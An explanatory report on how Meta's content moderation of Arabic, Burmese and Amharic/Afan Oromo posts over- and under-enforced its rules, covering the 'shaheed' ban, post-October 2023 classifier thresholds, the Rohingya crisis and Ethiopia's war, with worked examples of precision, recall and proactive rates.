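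Meta estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The estimate came from its policy experts and reviewers, not from a count. Meta had firmer evidence that, in the two months from 18 November 2021, the word made up the largest category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. It published no totals for either claim.

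### How a list and a word multiply removals

The rule was easy to apply to millions of posts because a reviewer or a program did not have to work out what the user meant, only whether the post used some form of the word to refer to a listed person. Each name that Meta added to the list extended the ban to every post that called that person "shaheed", in every language that has the word.

The list is also long, and users cannot see it. It includes at least every entry on three US government lists (foreign terrorist organisations, individual terrorists and drug traffickers) and the perpetrators of attacks that Meta designates. In 2022 Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities and used its process for removing names fewer than ten times.

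Where a listed group governs or fights, posts about everyday subjects can use "shaheed" with a listed person's name. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) gives the example of a resident complaining about the state of a road whose name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed person. Meta would have removed that complaint, along with a government press release that used the honorific in confirming a listed person's death and a human rights activist's post condemning the summary execution of a listed person.

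Meta and the Board both call such removals over-enforcement, but by the definition used here the removals correctly enforced a very broad rule. Suppose 1,000 posts call listed people "shaheed" and 300 of them praise violence. Software that removes all 1,000 has a precision of 30% measured against the rule's purpose but 100% measured against the rule itself, so an audit that compares decisions with the rule would find no errors.

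The Board thought the ban also caused errors in the strict sense. When a word counts as a violation in itself, reviewers and software are less likely to check whom it describes. A woman whose brother was killed in a terrorist attack might call him "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. Her post would contain the word and a listed name, but the word wouldn't refer to the listed person.

*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) describes two posts that Meta acted against, drawing on reports that users sent to the digital rights group 7amleh. One post said farewell to Sameh Aqtash, a Palestinian who was shot dead in the West Bank in February 2023 and had no ties to any listed organisation. The other was a user's tribute to his mother, who was killed in Gaza.

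These errors could go unnoticed in Meta's own figures. The company told the Board that it measured accuracy for its dangerous organisations policy as a whole, not for each type of violation. It has since introduced separate measures for each type but has not published the results.

### Three signals of violence

Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, but could not settle on a replacement. It asked the Board for an opinion in February 2023. The Board had almost finished when Hamas attacked Israel that October, and it delayed publication to check whether its advice still made sense.

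Researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed" from the period after the attack. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. This is good evidence that the word is ordinary in Arabic, but weaker evidence about the posts in dispute, because Meta was removing posts that called listed people "shaheed" and the researchers could see only what remained online. However, Meta told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used the word.

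The Board published its opinion on 26 March 2024 and advised Meta to end the ban. Meta should remove a post for calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post also contains one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack or other event that Meta has designated

Even then, a post that reports on, condemns or neutrally discusses the person should stay up. A post that glorifies violence or breaks another rule should come down whether or not it contains a signal.

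Meta had proposed six signals. The Board rejected references to military language and to arson or looting as too broad, and left out calls for violence against people because another policy already forbids them. It also narrowed Meta's "known real-world incidents of violence" to designated events.

Meta had offered a more cautious alternative, which required a post first to qualify as news, debate or condemnation and then to be free of signals. The Board expected this to need far more human review and cause more errors, since moderators would have to judge the context of each post. Looking for a weapon first is simpler, but news photographs often show a dead militant holding a gun, and a moderator still has to judge why the user shared the picture.

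### The case for keeping the ban

CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, had urged the Board to keep the ban and enforce it better. According to CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), its analysts checked 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that CyberWell had flagged as highly likely to be antisemitic. They readily found praise of listed people that Meta had failed to remove. Later examples included posts honouring Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's military wing, and members of Hezbollah. The Board had argued that Meta's other rules would deal with glorification if enforced accurately. CyberWell replied that Meta did not enforce them accurately, so dropping the ban would remove a safeguard.

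CyberWell selected the 300 posts for probable antisemitism, so they cannot show how much praise Meta missed. They do show under-enforcement, since Meta left up tributes to a Hamas commander even though the ban led it to remove road complaints and press releases. This could be a reason to enforce the ban more strictly, as CyberWell wanted, or to doubt that the ban improved safety much.

The two sides differ most over posts in which "shaheed" is the only praise. If a user shares a portrait of al-Arouri unarmed with the caption "the shaheed commander", the post may contain none of the three signals. Some Board members in the minority wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to honour killers, which can draw in recruits. Others in the minority preferred caution because nobody had adequate data on the harm the word causes or on how often Meta removed harmless uses.

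Meta had no concrete data connecting such posts with violence. It had found three court cases, in Denmark, Israel and the United States, that linked the word to terrorist offences. In the Danish and American cases, the defendants had written that they wished to die as a "shaheed", which differs from calling a dead man one. Meta acknowledged that the ban restricted speech, and the majority decided that an unproven cumulative harm did not outweigh that restriction.

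### Meta's change and the 19.5% rise

Before deciding on the central recommendation, Meta had staff label real posts from the markets where the word is common, to see what would stay up with three signals instead of six. On 2 July 2024 it agreed to adopt the Board's version in full. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) states that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, but gives no figures from the labeling exercise. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) described the blanket ban as effectively over.

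The Board also asked Meta to publish how accurate its classifiers for this policy are in different languages. Meta refused, citing unspecified "limitations", and considered the matter closed. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, complained that Meta had also ignored the Board's questions about the thresholds for automatic removal. Meta had answered those by pointing to its existing explanations of how classifiers work, which don't give the thresholds.

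The best-known measurement of the change comes from the Oversight Board's data team. Meta had given the Board access to the Meta Content Library, a research tool for studying public posts (Turner, 2025, *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*). According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), the team found that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" with over 50,000 views rose by 19.5% across Facebook and Instagram after the new policy took effect.

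A rise from 1,000 such posts a day to 1,195 would mean that the old rule had kept about 16% of them from appearing or from reaching that many viewers, but only if nothing else had changed. Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah in the months after July 2024, and such deaths prompt many posts containing the word. Users who had avoided the word may also have started writing it again, which would be a gain in expression but not a fall in wrong removals. The count includes every use of the word, although Meta had never banned most of them, and it leaves out ordinary users whose posts never reach 50,000 people.

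The figure is therefore consistent with the view that the ban had suppressed a good deal of speech, but it is not an error rate. It also does not resolve CyberWell's objection, because the additional posts could be news, mourning or praise of terrorists. Someone would have to read a sample of them to find out.

7amleh's records show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Of the 3,520 cases that Cristiano analysed from 2021 to 2025, 17 involved "shaheed", and the research team judged 12 of those wrongful. None of the 17 dated from July 2024 or later. At the earlier rate, about seven more would have arrived by the end of 2025, so the drop is probably not due to chance alone. However, the cases came from users who chose to complain, and after June 2024 they may have complained about other things instead.

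### Which thresholds Meta lowered in October 2023

Accounts of the weeks after 7 October often conflate several threshold changes. The percentages reported in newspapers refer to Instagram comments. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that Meta managers tightened the automatic filters as hateful comments from the region surged, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone. The figures appear in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's report.

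| What the threshold controlled | Where the content came from | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding comments on Instagram | Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt | From 80% to 40% |
| Hiding comments on Instagram | Palestinian territories | From 80% to 40%, then to 25% |
| Removing violent and graphic posts | Israel and Gaza, in all languages | Lowered; no figure published |
| Recommending doubtful posts on Facebook and Instagram | No area specified | Lowered; no figure published |

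If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, 20% to 60% of the comments scoring between 40% and 80% would be permitted under Meta's rules, as would 60% to 75% of those scoring between 25% and 40%. The last reduction, from 40% to 25%, which applied only to Palestinians, would then have hidden more permitted comments than violations. The real share could be higher or lower, because a classifier's scores can be too high or too low in a particular language, and Meta's tools had performed poorly in Palestinian Arabic.

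A Meta spokesperson explained that comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules more often, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. This aim is coherent, but it means hiding more comments that follow the rules. Suppose users in two places each write 10,000 comments, of which 100 are violations in the first place and 500 in the second. With the stronger classifier from the earlier threshold example, a recall of 60% leaves 40 violations visible in the first place and 200 in the second. Reducing the 200 to 40 requires a recall of 92%, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 12%. The software then hides about 1,140 permitted comments in the second place, compared with 99 in the first. In this example, Meta can equalise either the number of violations that remain visible or the risk of wrongful hiding, but not both.

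Some employees objected at the time. Documents behind the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024, also show that Instagram moderated Palestinians' comments more heavily after October 2023. An engineer had warned of "a new bias" against Palestinian users. Silicon UK's *Facebook ‘Restricted’ Palestinian News Content* reports that Meta confirmed the change, attributed it to a spike in hateful content from the Palestinian territories, and said it had since reversed the change, without giving a date.

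The lower threshold for violent and graphic posts was a separate measure, and a harsher one because it led to removal. Meta told the Board that it had put safety first while posts surged and it was short of human reviewers. It accepted that the change would remove more posts that its rules allowed. As of 11 December 2023, two months after the attack, it had not restored the old threshold.

Meta withheld the usual strikes when its matching software removed copies of a video that specialist teams had judged to violate its rules. It announced no such exemption for posts that a classifier removed based on its score alone, although the lower threshold made mistaken removals of that kind more likely.

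### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed just after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, one of whom had a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged news and human rights organisations.

Meta's software removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content, which banned videos showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, but software rejected the appeal too because the classifier gave the video a high score for breaking the rule. No person at Meta had looked at the post when the user took the case to the Oversight Board.

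After the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta examined the video and could not establish that it showed internal organs. The company conceded that it should have left the post up. It added that the post belonged on Instagram even if organs were visible, because the user was raising awareness of the violence. Meta restored the video for adults only, behind a warning screen, and set its matching software to treat identical copies the same way. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, published that December, the Board approved the warning screen but objected that Meta had also barred the video from recommendations.

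The appeal failed as a safeguard because it relied on the same classifier that had made the first decision. If a classifier mistakes a head wound for exposed organs with high confidence, checking its confidence again confirms the mistake.

The rule made matters worse by not letting reviewers put a warning screen on images of internal organs instead of deleting them, even though its stated purpose allowed graphic images that expose abuses. The software also did not appear able to add a warning screen based on a caption.

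The Board wrote only that the lowered threshold may have contributed to this removal. The video scored high enough for Meta to reject the appeal automatically, so it might have exceeded the old threshold too, but Meta published neither the score nor the thresholds. The case is therefore only weak evidence about the October changes, though it is strong evidence against fully automatic appeals. Wrong removals in those weeks affected both sides. In the Board's companion case, Meta had taken down a post about hostages kidnapped from Israel.

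### The 1,050 cases from Human Rights Watch

The largest collection of complaints from the first weeks of the war came from Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, which published *Meta's Broken Promises* in December 2023. In October it had posted requests in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok, asking the public for evidence of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. People replied by email with screenshots and details of what had happened.

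By 28 November the researchers had 1,285 reports. They discarded those with too little evidence, those on other subjects, and those about posts that might incite violence or that they could not confirm as peaceful. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel. The cases included removals, suspended accounts, lost features such as live video, and suspected cuts in reach, which are hard to verify.

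Several kinds of error recurred too often to be accidental. In hundreds of cases, Meta removed comments such as "Free Palestine" or "Ceasefire Now" as spam, the reason it gave most often. Hundreds more cases involved neutral mentions of Hamas. Meta also removed several users' posts of a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter under its rule against nudity, although both were fully clothed. In over 300 cases, users could not appeal because the option was missing or did not work.

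The 1,050 cases cannot show how often Meta made such mistakes, because Human Rights Watch had no count of all the posts about the war or of all the posts that Meta removed. The ratio of 1,049 to one does not measure bias either, because it depends on who saw the request for cases, who felt wronged and who trusted the organisation enough to write. Human Rights Watch warned that its cases might not reflect the overall distribution. It also did not study harmful posts that Meta left up, so the collection cannot show whether over-enforcement exceeded under-enforcement.

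The findings are also limited as evidence about Arabic because most of the posts were in English, so they are better evidence of how Meta handled the subject than of how its software handled the language. The researchers also judged posts by whether human rights law protected them as expression, a broader test than Meta's rules, so some of the removals they counted as censorship may have been correct enforcement of the policy on dangerous organisations, which the group considers too sweeping.

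Meta told Human Rights Watch that its teams considered the context of hostage images and could make exceptions for newsworthy posts. A year later, it told the BBC that any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed a particular voice was "unequivocally false", according to Arab News' *Facebook restricts war-related content in Palestinian territories, BBC investigation claims*. That reply addresses intent, but Human Rights Watch had described the suppression as systemic, which a low threshold and a broad rule can cause without anyone intending it.

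7amleh appealed to Meta on behalf of users, and Cristiano found that the company admitted a wrongful removal in 14 appeals, or 0.8%, before 7 October 2023 and in 248, or 23%, afterwards. Lower thresholds would be expected to produce such a large increase, but it could also mean that Meta became more willing to admit mistakes under public pressure. Meta did not respond to nearly half of 7amleh's appeals over the five years.

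## Burmese on Facebook: missed incitement and wrongly removed words

Most of the evidence on Arabic concerns posts that Meta removed. In Burmese, the main language of Myanmar, the most serious documented failure is that Facebook left up calls to kill the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the army's 2017 campaign against them. Facebook also wrongly deleted Burmese posts about chairs and split peas that year.

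The army's crackdown followed attacks on police stations by Rohingya militants in August 2017, and some 700,000 people fled the country. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) recommended that an international tribunal investigate and prosecute senior generals for genocide. According to TIME, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media, which in Myanmar meant Facebook, had played a "determining role" in the conflict. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, was more cautious, noting that people had linked posts to violence but that nobody fully understood the connection. It is easier to establish whether the posts broke Facebook's rules.

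### Hateful posts that stayed up

Reporters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims for Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Almost all were in Burmese. Users called Muslims dogs and maggots and urged others to shoot or burn them. Some of the material had been online for six years, and the vast majority was still there in early August 2018, almost a year after the crackdown on the Rohingya began.

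Facebook's rules banned violent and dehumanising speech about ethnic groups. When Reuters sent the company some of the posts, Facebook removed them and agreed that "all of it violated our policies", so the under-enforcement on those posts is not in dispute. The collection can't show what share of hate speech Facebook missed, because the researchers searched for hateful posts and mostly found ones that were still online. They could have found a thousand such posts whether Facebook was removing 90% of the hate speech or 1%.

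The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that gathers evidence for prosecutions, later studied a different sample. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) covers material from 43 pages between July and December 2017. According to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), 37 of the pages had no visible link to the military, and investigators found hate speech on 30 of those. The pages often shared creators, administrators and editors. A classifier that scores one post at a time would not detect such a network. Facebook eventually took the 37 pages down for "inauthentic behaviour", meaning they misled people about who ran them. The figure of 30 out of 37 applies to this network, not to Burmese Facebook in general.

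### Who could read the posts

In 2012 only about 1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. Then the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook gained users much faster than it hired people who could read Burmese. The reviewer numbers below for 2014 and 2015 come from Reuters. The number for June 2018 comes from *Update on Myanmar*, by Su (2018), a product manager at Facebook, and the number for November 2018 comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, by Warofka (2018), a product policy manager there. The last two ratios use Reuters' figure of 18 million active users in 2018.

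| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | unknown |
| Early 2015 | 2 | unknown |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | just over 60 | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 180,000 |

None of these sources gives a number for August 2017, when it mattered most, but it was presumably between four and sixty. A Facebook official told Reuters in 2018 that the worldwide total was "impossible to know".

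In the early years, the outsourced team in Manila that handled posts from Myanmar read English but not Burmese. One former worker recalled that reviewers faced with possible hate speech would answer "I don't know the language" and leave the problem to Facebook. Former reviewers also told Reuters that they sometimes had only seconds to decide and that they were trained to keep a post up if in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

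The reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user reports and did not search for hate speech themselves, so a post that nobody reported would usually stay up. Reporting was hard because Facebook's interface, including the reporting tool, was at first only in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Volunteers later helped translate it.

Even activists who knew the reporting system struggled with it. One reported a photograph of an aid worker, posted with a caption calling him "a traitor to the nation". Facebook replied that the photo broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photo and not the words above it. By then users had shared the post at least 229 times. Su conceded in August 2018 that users still reported little bad content in Burmese, and blamed the reporting tools, how fonts displayed and users' unfamiliarity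 with the rules.

### One word, several spellings

The font problem also affected the software. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode, the international standard, assigns numbers to the characters of every major script, including Burmese. Most people in Myanmar used a different encoding called Zawgyi, which was on over 90% of the country's phones in 2018. Zawgyi uses the same range of numbers as Unicode but assigns some of them to different characters. Text typed in one encoding therefore looks garbled on a device set to the other, and Zawgyi users could not properly read Facebook's help pages.

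Zawgyi also lets people store the same visible word in several ways. It has more than one code point for some characters, and a vowel can come before or after its consonant. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an engineering article from 2019, compares this to an English system in which CAT and CTA look identical. If a slur contains three characters with two possible codes each, users can type it in eight ways that readers can't tell apart. A filter that lists only one of the eight misses the others. Classifiers are also harder to train, because the few examples available are spread over many spellings. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, the extra code points also made translation and searching harder.

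From about the autumn of 2018, Facebook converted Burmese text to Unicode before passing it to its classifiers. The software first has to guess which encoding the writer used, since the code points alone don't identify it. Facebook trained a model on public posts of known encoding to estimate whether a sequence of code points is more likely in Zawgyi or in Unicode. The model is less accurate on short texts such as comments. Conversion also doesn't help with Shan or Mon, two minority languages that Zawgyi can't represent.

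Facebook employees who knew no Burmese could not have relied on the site's translation button to check what a post meant. Reuters found a post from August 2017 that told readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent) they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. The button translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation does not prove that the detection system failed on the post.

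### A slur inside the word for chair

In May 2017, three months before the army's campaign, Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar". The same characters begin several ordinary Burmese words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain).

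English filters make similar mistakes when they find a rude word inside a harmless one, but developers can reduce these mistakes by requiring a space on both sides of the word. Burmese writers don't normally put spaces between words, so the software must first work out where each word begins and ends, using a dictionary or a trained model. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a slur from a harmless word that contains it.

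Dozens of users reported temporary bans, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*. One of them, Yarzar Soe-Oo, had joked about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair, so his post contained the string twice but not the slur. Another, Aung Kaung Myat, could not post, like or share for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts with the word "kalar". His post did contain the slur, but he was discussing it, not using it against anyone. Better word division would have kept the soup joke up, but to leave the second post up, the software would have had to recognise why he mentioned the word.

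In response, a Facebook spokeswoman quoted by Rappler said that the company was working to combat hate speech and that its teams processed millions of reported items a week. Her answer suggests human error, but someone who reads Burmese would be unlikely to mistake the word for "chair" for an insult. The removals look more like the result of text matching, either by software alone or by a reviewer who relied on a match and couldn't read the rest of the post. Victoire Rio and Htaike Htaike Aung of the Tech Accountability Initiative, a group that follows Facebook's conduct in Myanmar, attributed the removals to a keyword that Facebook had added to a list of slurs. Their submission, printed in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-007-FB-UA*, describes a "mass removal" that also affected posts with the verb "to cure".

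Nobody outside Facebook knows how many posts the filter removed, or how many of them were abusive. The company had already rejected such filtering in principle. EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* points out that Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive, wrote in 2017 that judging whether a word is hate speech requires context. Meta's ban on "shaheed" in Arabic also ignored what the writer meant, but the posts it removed did contain the word Meta intended to ban.

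Facebook deleted jokes about soup that contained the string "kalar" but left up calls for extermination that contained it too. Besides the call to kill that Facebook mistranslated, Reuters found a September 2017 post that called the Rohingya "non-human kalar dogs" and urged readers to destroy their race. Users wrote both posts after the filter had started, and both were still online the following summer. Facebook may have relaxed the filter after the complaints, or the filter may have missed some Zawgyi spellings.

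### Two posts that the Oversight Board restored

By 2021 Facebook had a Burmese review team, and the errors that reached the Oversight Board were subtler. On 29 October 2020, ten days before a general election in Myanmar, a user posted two photographs of a Syrian Kurdish toddler who had drowned on the way to Europe. The text asked why Muslims reacted with killings to cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in France but said little about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Facebook removed the post because it translated one sentence as saying that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically", and its rules forbade generalisations about a religious group's mental deficiencies.

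In *Myanmar post about Muslims*, a January 2021 decision, the Oversight Board's translators translated a sentence from a removed post as "those male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset". The Board read this as part of a comment on inconsistent reactions. Its experts said that calling Muslims mentally ill was not a strong theme of anti-Muslim rhetoric in Myanmar. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post, though it called the company's caution before an election understandable.

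The case is weak evidence of mistranslation, because the Board's translation is still a negative remark about Muslim men. The two sides disagreed more about whether to judge the sentence alone or with the rest of the post. Muslim Advocates' *Facebook Oversight Board ‘Bent Over Backwards’ to Protect Anti-Muslim Hate* (2021) called the Board's distinction "absurd" and the post dangerous. Counting this removal as a false positive would mean adopting the Board's view of a disputed case.

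The second decision, the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, from August 2021, documents a clearer mistake. The army had seized power on 1 February 2021. In April a user proposed ways to cut off its funding, such as paying taxes to a committee of elected legislators who opposed the coup. About half a million people viewed the post, and none reported it. The post contained the phrase "$ta-yote", in which the dollar sign stands for the swear word *sout*. *Ta-yote* can mean China, the Chinese state or Chinese people. Facebook translated the phrase as "fucking Chinese" and removed the post as an attack on people for their national origin. The phrase appeared in a sentence about China's financial policy in Hong Kong, and both the Board's translators were certain that *ta-yote* there meant the Chinese state.

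The removal began when Facebook's software picked a reshared copy of the post as a possible training example for improving the classifier. A reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it. An automated account then sent the original post to two more reviewers, who agreed with the first. When the user appealed, a fourth reviewer also agreed.

All four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team, so hiring more Burmese speakers would not necessarily have prevented the error. They were working under an unpublished instruction to treat a curse with the word "Chinese" as aimed at both the people and the state unless the user made clear they meant only the state. The instruction is poorly suited to Burmese, which uses one word for both. The Board thought the user had supplied enough context even under this instruction. It also asked Facebook to make its internal guidance available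 in the languages its reviewers work in.

Facebook used the post to train its classifier, and the four matching verdicts could easily have made the label seem reliable. This put similar criticism of China at risk of removal. Such criticism was common in Myanmar after the coup because many people saw the Chinese government as the army's protector. The Board told Facebook to mark the post as permitted in its training data.

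Burmese speakers disagreed even about the swear word. Free Expression Myanmar, a local rights group, commented that the word was too mild to count as profanity because a teacher might use it to scold a child. An anonymous commenter called it a misogynistic reference to female anatomy and thought Facebook should perhaps ban the word but leave the rest of the post up.

### Why a rising proactive rate can hide misses

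In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations in Myanmar, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It also began deleting false claims that could contribute to imminent violence, and engineers were building software to find abusive posts in Burmese. By November this software could also reduce the reach of violent or dehumanising comments until a person had reviewed them. This limits the harm a comment can do before review, but harmless comments flagged by mistake also reach fewer people until they are reviewed.

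To show progress, Facebook cited its proactive rate for hate speech in Myanmar, which is the share of the items it acted on that it found before users reported them. The rate rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. That quarter Facebook acted on about 64,000 items, so it found roughly 40,000 itself and about 24,000 through reports.

Let *S* be the violations that Facebook finds itself and removes, *R* those it removes after a report, and *M* those it misses. If every removal is correct, then:

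- Proactive rate = *S* ÷ (*S* + *R*)
- Recall = (*S* + *R*) ÷ (*S* + *R* + *M*)

Only the second formula includes the misses, *M*. Facebook's recall in the third quarter of 2018 was 64% if users wrote 100,000 hateful items and 6.4% if they wrote a million, while the proactive rate is 63% in both cases.

A rise in the rate is just as ambiguous. The next table uses invented numbers for a quarter with 300,000 violations. The first row uses the 13% rate that Facebook reported for late 2017, and the next two rows reach 63% in different ways.

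| Situation | Found by Facebook | Removed after reports | Missed | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,900 | 26,100 | 270,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Detection improves | 44,500 | 26,100 | 229,400 | 63% | 24% |
| Detection stays the same, reports collapse | 3,900 | 2,290 | 293,810 | 63% | 2% |
| Detection improves, and so does reporting | 44,500 | 60,000 | 195,500 | 43% | 35% |

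The last row has the best recall but a lower proactive rate than the two above it. Repairing the reporting tools in Myanmar could therefore have lowered Facebook's headline proactive rate even as the company removed more hate speech. Facebook probably did detect more in 2018, given its new staff and software, but Su and Warofka gave no totals for the earlier quarters, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from better detection.

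Wrong removals can also raise the rate. If software deletes a post about split peas as hate speech before anyone reports it, the post counts as hate speech found proactively. The rate also reflects more than software, since Su credited the improvement to both technology and people.

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer that the company's systems had caught inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local organisations disputed this, replying, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and Zuckerberg apologised.

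### Both errors around the coup

Facebook made automated moderation the default for Burmese in 2020, according to Rio and Aung's submission to the Oversight Board. They reported a significant increase in false positives, which restricted speech around the election and the coup. They gave no figures, but Free Expression Myanmar also thought wrongful restrictions had been growing for two years.

Rio and Aung also searched Facebook for "$ta-yote". All the results were comments users had added when sharing someone else's post, and only a small minority seemed to break the rules. They inferred that Facebook applied its slur list to original posts but not to these comments. If so, Facebook would wrongly remove some harmless original posts containing listed words and miss some abusive comments containing the same words.

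Facebook was also still missing dangerous posts. A Reuters investigation cited by Media Matters reported that, in the weeks before the coup, dozens of accounts and pages alleged election fraud and called for the army to step in, and that their posts spread widely before Facebook acted. Campaigners have since tested Facebook's screening with hateful adverts in Burmese, a method others used in Somali and Swahili.

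These sources do not show which error was larger after 2020. In 2018, BSR found that most of the people it consulted in Myanmar worried more about dangerous posts than about excessive removals. One said they were dealing with situations "where lives are at risk". BSR recommended that Facebook publish a version of its enforcement report for Myanmar alone, but the precision figures Meta published in 2026 are still global averages.

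## Amharic and Afan Oromo: an audit of three classifiers in Ethiopia

In November 2020 war broke out in Ethiopia between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. As in Myanmar, Facebook left up posts that called for violence against an ethnic group. Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages are Amharic, the working language of the federal government, and Afan Oromo, which has the most native speakers. Unlike Burmese, both have a published test of moderation software that measures over-removal as well as under-removal. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, concludes from this test that the software mostly fails by missing hate speech. That is true of the posts in the test, but at the same error rates the software would wrongly flag more posts than it missed if hateful posts were as rare as they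 are on a real platform.

### What Facebook could detect during the war

Frances Haugen, who leaked the documents on Arabic moderation, told the US Senate in October 2021 that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. According to Chala, she reported that the company's hate speech classifiers covered only two of the country's six most-spoken languages. In the other four, Facebook presumably depended on users to report hateful posts. A language counts as covered even if its classifier works badly.

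Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports a lawsuit against Meta, says Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia in late 2021, working in three languages (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*). Meta has said it employs people with local expertise and keeps developing its ability to catch violations in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

Facebook may have left some hateful posts up by choice, rather than because it failed to detect them. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, cites an internal document as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals would have hurt a measure of user engagement. Local organisations that Meta had recruited to warn it about dangerous posts also complained that it was indifferent, and one recalled Facebook staff replying that they were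 not "arbiters of truth". If these accounts are right, a better classifier would have found more hate speech that Facebook would still have chosen not to delete.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users falsely accused him of supporting the TPLF and published his home address. A second post, a day after the first, urged readers to "drink his blood". His son, Abrham Meareg, told Goldberg that he reported the posts repeatedly and that Facebook ignored him. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Eight days later, Abrham says, Facebook told him that the posts violated its rules.

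If his account is accurate, Facebook itself confirmed this case of under-enforcement. His account doesn't show which part of the system failed. The software may have missed the posts, the reports may have sat in a queue, or a reviewer may have misjudged the posts.

In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated Facebook content for the region. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian employee of Amnesty International who had been falsely called a TPLF agent in Facebook posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. All three argue that Facebook's recommendation system amplified violent posts, which is a broader charge than failing to delete them. Their demands include a formal apology, a restitution fund for victims and changes to the algorithm that selects what users see, according to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead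 for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in the country, and that Facebook's terms of service required such disputes to be heard in the United States. The High Court rejected this in April 2025 because a moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. It also ruled that the case needed more than one judge, and Amnesty International reported that the file went to the Chief Justice so that the judges could be appointed.

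No court has yet decided whether Meta is liable. In October 2026 Meta's appeal on jurisdiction was still pending. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Gathimba notes that the truce of November 2022 had collapsed by then.

### Two posts before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has ruled on two posts from the war, both in Amharic. The first accused Tigrayan forces of killing and raping people in the Raya Kobo area with the help of Tigrayan civilians. Meta removed it as hate speech, then decided this was a mistake and restored it after the Board took up the case. In December 2021 the Board ruled that the removal had been right, because such an unverified accusation could lead to violence. In the second post, Tigray's regional government urged federal soldiers to turn their guns on the prime minister's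 side. Amharic-speaking reviewers left it up, but Meta removed it two days later, and the Board agreed with the removal in October 2022.

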